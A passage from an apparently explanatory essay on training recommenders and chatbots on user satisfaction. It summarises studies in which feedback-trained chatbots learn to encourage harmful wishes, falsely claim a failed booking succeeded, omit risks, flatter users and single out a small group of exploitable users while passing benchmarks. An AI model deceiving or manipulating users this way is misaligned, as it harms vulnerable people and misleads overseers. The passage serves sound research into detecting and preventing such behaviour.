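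Multiplying by p is the same as adding a term that is never positive, $-(1-p)\,r_e$, or $-r_e$ below the cut-off, so high predicted satisfaction can't make up for an item that nobody watches. The general ceiling from earlier also applies if the multiplier acts on each item's reward separately. If the most engaging policy gets 30% of its engagement from items below the cut-off and the rest from items with p = 0.9, the new policy can lose at most 30% + (0.1 × 70%) = 37% of the engagement. A designer who distrusts engagement as a goal may want to lose some of it.

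Christakopoulou and colleagues ran the system for over a month on randomly assigned users and compared it with the same system trained on engagement alone.

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Satisfied engagement | +0.23% |
| Unsatisfying engagement | −0.93% |
| 5-star survey responses | +0.48% |
| 1- and 2-star survey responses | −1.89% |
| Likes | +0.53% |
| Dislikes | −1.11% |
| Dismissals | −3.03% |

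The first two rows depend on a second model that predicts survey answers, so they could miss the same things the reward misses, although that model had a different design and different inputs. Likes, dislikes and dismissals are better evidence because they were not among the satisfaction network's inputs or targets. All the gains are small. They also reflect only how people felt about an item soon after consuming it, and someone who believed a misleading video may well give it five stars.

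Two other companies have since reported systems based on surveys. Li, He and colleagues (2026) describe one at the Chinese video company Kuaishou in *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation*. Kuaishou asks viewers whether they are satisfied with the current video. The question appears on about 0.5% of views, and fewer than 2% of viewers who see it respond, so fewer than one view in 10,000 produces an answer. To keep the much larger volume of viewing data from outweighing these answers, Li and colleagues gave the answers a small, separate set of model parameters. They report that the system consistently improved satisfaction measures in live tests. But the question can appear after only seven seconds of a video, so the answers reflect how viewers feel in the moment and not whether they later regret watching.

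Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes a model that predicts how well a video matches a user's interests. It was trained on survey answers, given on a five-point scale and weighted to correct for people who don't respond. Its precision in identifying true interests was 63.2%, compared with 48.3% for Meta's earlier rules. The prediction is one input to the ranking and gives promising videos a "modest boost" while demoting others. In a test with over 10 million users, high survey ratings rose by 5.4%, low ones fell by 6.84%, and total engagement rose by 5.2%. These are Meta's own figures. The model adjusts a ranking score, not the reward of a learning agent.

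Some researchers train on estimates of satisfaction but judge the result by viewing behaviour. The main live result in *MTRec* (2025) is a rise of about 7% in average viewing time. *Uncertainty as Remedy* (2026) corrects for bias in satisfaction labels and improved both Kuaishou's questionnaire system and another one in seven-day live tests. Its satisfaction measures are retention, watch time, likes, comments and similar behaviour. Yet satisfaction surveys are needed because viewing time is not a reliable sign of satisfaction.

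### Language models trained on user feedback

Unlike a video recommender, which can only choose among existing items, a chatbot can write whatever the particular user will approve of. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested what a chatbot learns when user approval is its only reward. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already had safety training. Other language models played the users and gave the feedback. After each round of conversations, the researchers trained the chatbot to write more like its approved answers and less like its disapproved ones, repeating this until approval stopped rising.

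| Setting | What earned approval | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style talk | Support for a harmful wish, such as using drugs | To encourage the wish |
| Booking a trip when the booking tool fails | Not mentioning the error | To claim success, or talk the user out of the trip |
| Advice on trying something harmful | A pleasant experience after doing it | To leave out the risks |
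| Political questions | Agreement | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. It also appeared in models from a different family, Gemma 2, with up to 27 billion parameters.

Real users would not all approve of such answers, so Williams and colleagues made only some of the simulated therapy users easy to exploit. The exploitable users' background descriptions suggested that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, while the other users seemed independent. When just 2% of users were exploitable, the chatbot learned to recognise them and encouraged their harmful wishes, while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

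The theory predicts this, because the user's description is part of the state. Exploiting a few users raises the reward without changing anything for the others, so being few does not protect them. A loss budget does not protect them either, because it limits only the average loss. If the support assistant completely fails 2% of its users, its average task return falls by only 0.2.

Williams and colleagues also let one of the trained chatbots write out its reasoning before it answered. In that reasoning, the chatbot nearly always justified its harmful advice as good for the user, so a developer checking it for openly bad intentions would seldom have found them. Williams and colleagues point out that written reasoning may not reflect how a model reaches its answer.

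None of these experiments involved real users. Williams and colleagues concede that the feedback in the advice setting is unrealistic, and they chose all four settings because they expected problems there. A concurrent study they cite, by Wen and colleagues, did use real people and found that training on human ratings can teach models to mislead the raters about whether an answer is correct. The experiments also tested user feedback without a task reward that opposed it, so they can't show how much of that feedback a developer could safely mix in.

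### Training a model to sound warm

In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) tested whether a developer could make a model comforting by changing only its tone. They used five models, from the 8-billion-parameter Llama-8b to GPT-4o. They instructed GPT-4o to make 3,667 chatbot responses from real conversations warmer without changing the meaning or the facts, then trained each model to imitate the rewritten responses.

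The warm models made more mistakes on questions about general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine. The table shows how many percentage points warmth training added to the error rate, averaged over models and tasks.

| What the user's message contained | Added errors |
|---|---|
| Only the question | 7.4 |
| The question and admiration or deference towards the model | 5.2 |
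| The question and sadness | 11.9 |
| The question and a wrong belief about the answer | 11.0 |
| The question, a wrong belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

The paper's abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points, well above the average for plain questions. The Oxford Internet Institute's web page about the study, *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (2026), gives an example in which most models' responses describe the claim that coughing prevents a heart attack as a hoax, while a warm model's response might describe coughing as "an interesting response".

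To check whether warmth, rather than the extra training, caused the errors, Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of the models on the same conversations in a cold, concise style. The cold models' error rates ranged from 13 points lower than the originals' to 3 points higher. The warm models wrote shorter answers, but after adjusting for length, their error rate on plain questions was still 7.0 points higher than the originals'. A developer relying on standard tests would have missed the problem. The warm models' scores on knowledge and mathematics hardly changed, except that the smallest model lost 8.6 points on one test, and the models refused harmful requests about as often as before.

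These models learned by imitating examples, with no added reward, so the results don't measure how much accuracy a model would lose for a given weight on warmth. Nothing in the training penalised a wrong answer. A model trained on R + λF, with R for correctness, would lose reward whenever its warmth led to a mistake, and might learn to be warm without the mistakes. The study does show that warmth and agreement tend to occur together in these models, even when the training examples are supposed to keep the facts intact. Training with a warmth reward would start from that association, and the task reward would have to undo it.

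### Whether people trust flattery

Rewarding a model for users' approval may not discourage flattery, because people don't generally dislike it. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did, including when the users described deception or something illegal. In three experiments with 2,405 participants, even one conversation with a sycophantic model made people less willing to take responsibility in a conflict with someone else and to repair the damage.

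The same people liked the sycophantic models. A 2025 preprint with the same title reports two predecessors or early versions of these experiments, with 1,604 participants, some of whom discussed a real conflict from their own lives. Participants rated sycophantic answers as higher in quality, trusted the sycophantic model more, and were more willing to use it again.

A reward based on ratings, trust or return visits would therefore have favoured the answers that left people less willing to make amends. A chatbot can gain trust by agreeing with users, unlike the robot in Guo and colleagues' model.

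### The case for rewarding what users think

Dropping user-facing rewards altogether would also fail people, because a correct answer doesn't help them if they reject or misread it. Suppose a curt assistant is right 95% of the time and people act on 60% of its answers, while a friendlier one is right 90% of the time and people act on 80%. If people are as likely to act on a wrong answer as a right one, they would act on a correct answer in 57% of cases with the curt assistant and 72% with the friendlier one.

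| Assistant | Acts on a right answer | Acts on a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Curt | 57% | 3% |
| Friendly | 72% | 8% |

The friendly assistant is better, by 64 to 54, if acting on a wrong answer does as much harm as acting on a right one does good. The two assistants are equal if the harm is three times the good, and the curt assistant is better if the harm is greater than that. Friendliness could therefore justify some loss of accuracy when an assistant helps someone choose a film, but not when it advises on a drug dose.

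Users also know things that no automatic check can measure, such as whether a repaired device works in their home. OpenAI notes that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. Christakopoulou and colleagues argue that without satisfaction data, a recommender learns only from what people do, which can differ greatly from what they say they want.

### Later and better-informed feedback

The weaknesses that Williams and colleagues identify in user feedback include that people give it before the consequences appear and can't see everything the chatbot did. In the booking example, suppose users give a rating of 1 when the chatbot falsely claims success, 0.6 when it talks them out of the trip, and 0.3 when it admits the failure. If the developer asks for the rating a week later, some users will have found out that they have no ticket. If those users rate the chatbot 0, lying gets a lower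 average rating than admitting the failure once more than 70% of users find out. Showing users the failed booking straight away would have the same effect.

Neither change helps a user whom the chatbot has talked out of the trip, because that user has no missing ticket to discover. Similarly, someone who didn't apologise after a quarrel because a chatbot said they were in the right may never learn what an apology would have achieved.

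Developers can also track whether people come back. *Retentive Relevance* (2025) links a survey measure of individual posts and videos to later retention, and reports that using this measure to rank content improved engagement and retention and reduced exposure to low-quality content. For chatbots, retention is a doubtful substitute for benefit, because people were more willing to return to the sycophantic models. Training for long-term approval also gives a model more opportunity to influence the user. Williams and colleagues found no significant increase in harm when they trained over conversations of up to 10 steps rather than one or two, but they attribute this to unstable training and expect better methods to make manipulation more effective.

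### Separate checks on the answer

A developer can have someone other than the user check each answer. The simplest way to use the result is to give the satisfaction reward only to answers that pass, as some developers do with length rewards. A pleasant but wrong answer then gets no extra reward. But the check has to cover everything in the answer, or the support assistant could still fix the fault and blame the manufacturer.

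Williams and colleagues tested a related method, in which GPT-4o-mini judged each conversation and removed harmful ones from the training data. They tried a general instruction, a list of principles, a five-point scale of harm, and using the rejected answers as examples of what to avoid. The filters often reduced the harm, but no version was clearly best. In the booking setting, the chatbot stopped lying about the booking but learned to steer users away from it. Under the ratings above, once the lie is removed, talking the user out of the trip is the highest-rated option, ahead of honesty.

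They also mixed ordinary safety training into each round, but even when it made up as much as 75% of the data, it didn't reduce the harmful behaviour much in the therapy setting. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest, but did not test, rewarding warmth and accuracy together or training on examples of warm but honest disagreement, such as the responses of skilled therapists.

### Limits on the influence of user feedback

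Meta's modest boost and the multiplier used by Christakopoulou and colleagues both limit how much a satisfaction estimate can change the final score. A loss budget would do the same for a chatbot. It could have protected the primary reward in OpenAI's update, provided that this reward was a reliable guide and training enforced the budget.

When the two explanations of the fault are otherwise tied, even a small weight on the rating favours the false one, but a cap on the rating can prevent this. If ratings above 0.7 earn nothing extra, both explanations earn 0.7, and the assistant has no reason to prefer the false one. With the same cap, lying about the booking would still earn more than honesty (0.7 against 0.3), because people dislike the honest answer in that case. The cap would also remove the incentive to improve service that already rates 0.7. Moskovitz and colleagues used a similar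 idea to limit reward models, though they did not study flattery.

### Testing for flattery before release

OpenAI's plan to test for sycophancy adds a check that was obviously missing, but its usefulness depends on the test chosen. Williams and colleagues tested their trained chatbots on published benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity, and the scores often barely differed from the original model's. For the therapy chatbot that targeted 2% of users, the difference disappeared. Adding safety training improved the scores even though the harmful behaviour remained.

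An A/B test can be even more misleading. Among 10,000 users, 200 might be exploitable. If their average rating rises from 0.5 to 1 while everyone else's stays the same, the overall average rises by 0.01, so the harm looks like a small improvement.

The warmth experiments suggest a better test, which is to ask the same factual question several times and vary only what the user reveals. The user might state a wrong belief in one version, express sadness in another, and show signs of dependence on the chatbot in a third. If the facts in the answer change between versions, the model is adapting them to the user. Personal advice is harder to test this way, because a good adviser gives different people different advice.

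Language models can help review the answers, but in the experiments by Williams and colleagues they recognised open encouragement of harm much better than subtle steering. The test conversations also have to resemble those used in training, or they may never trigger behaviour the model has learned for particular users. Outside evaluators usually can't see the training conversations, so the developer has to do much of this testing.
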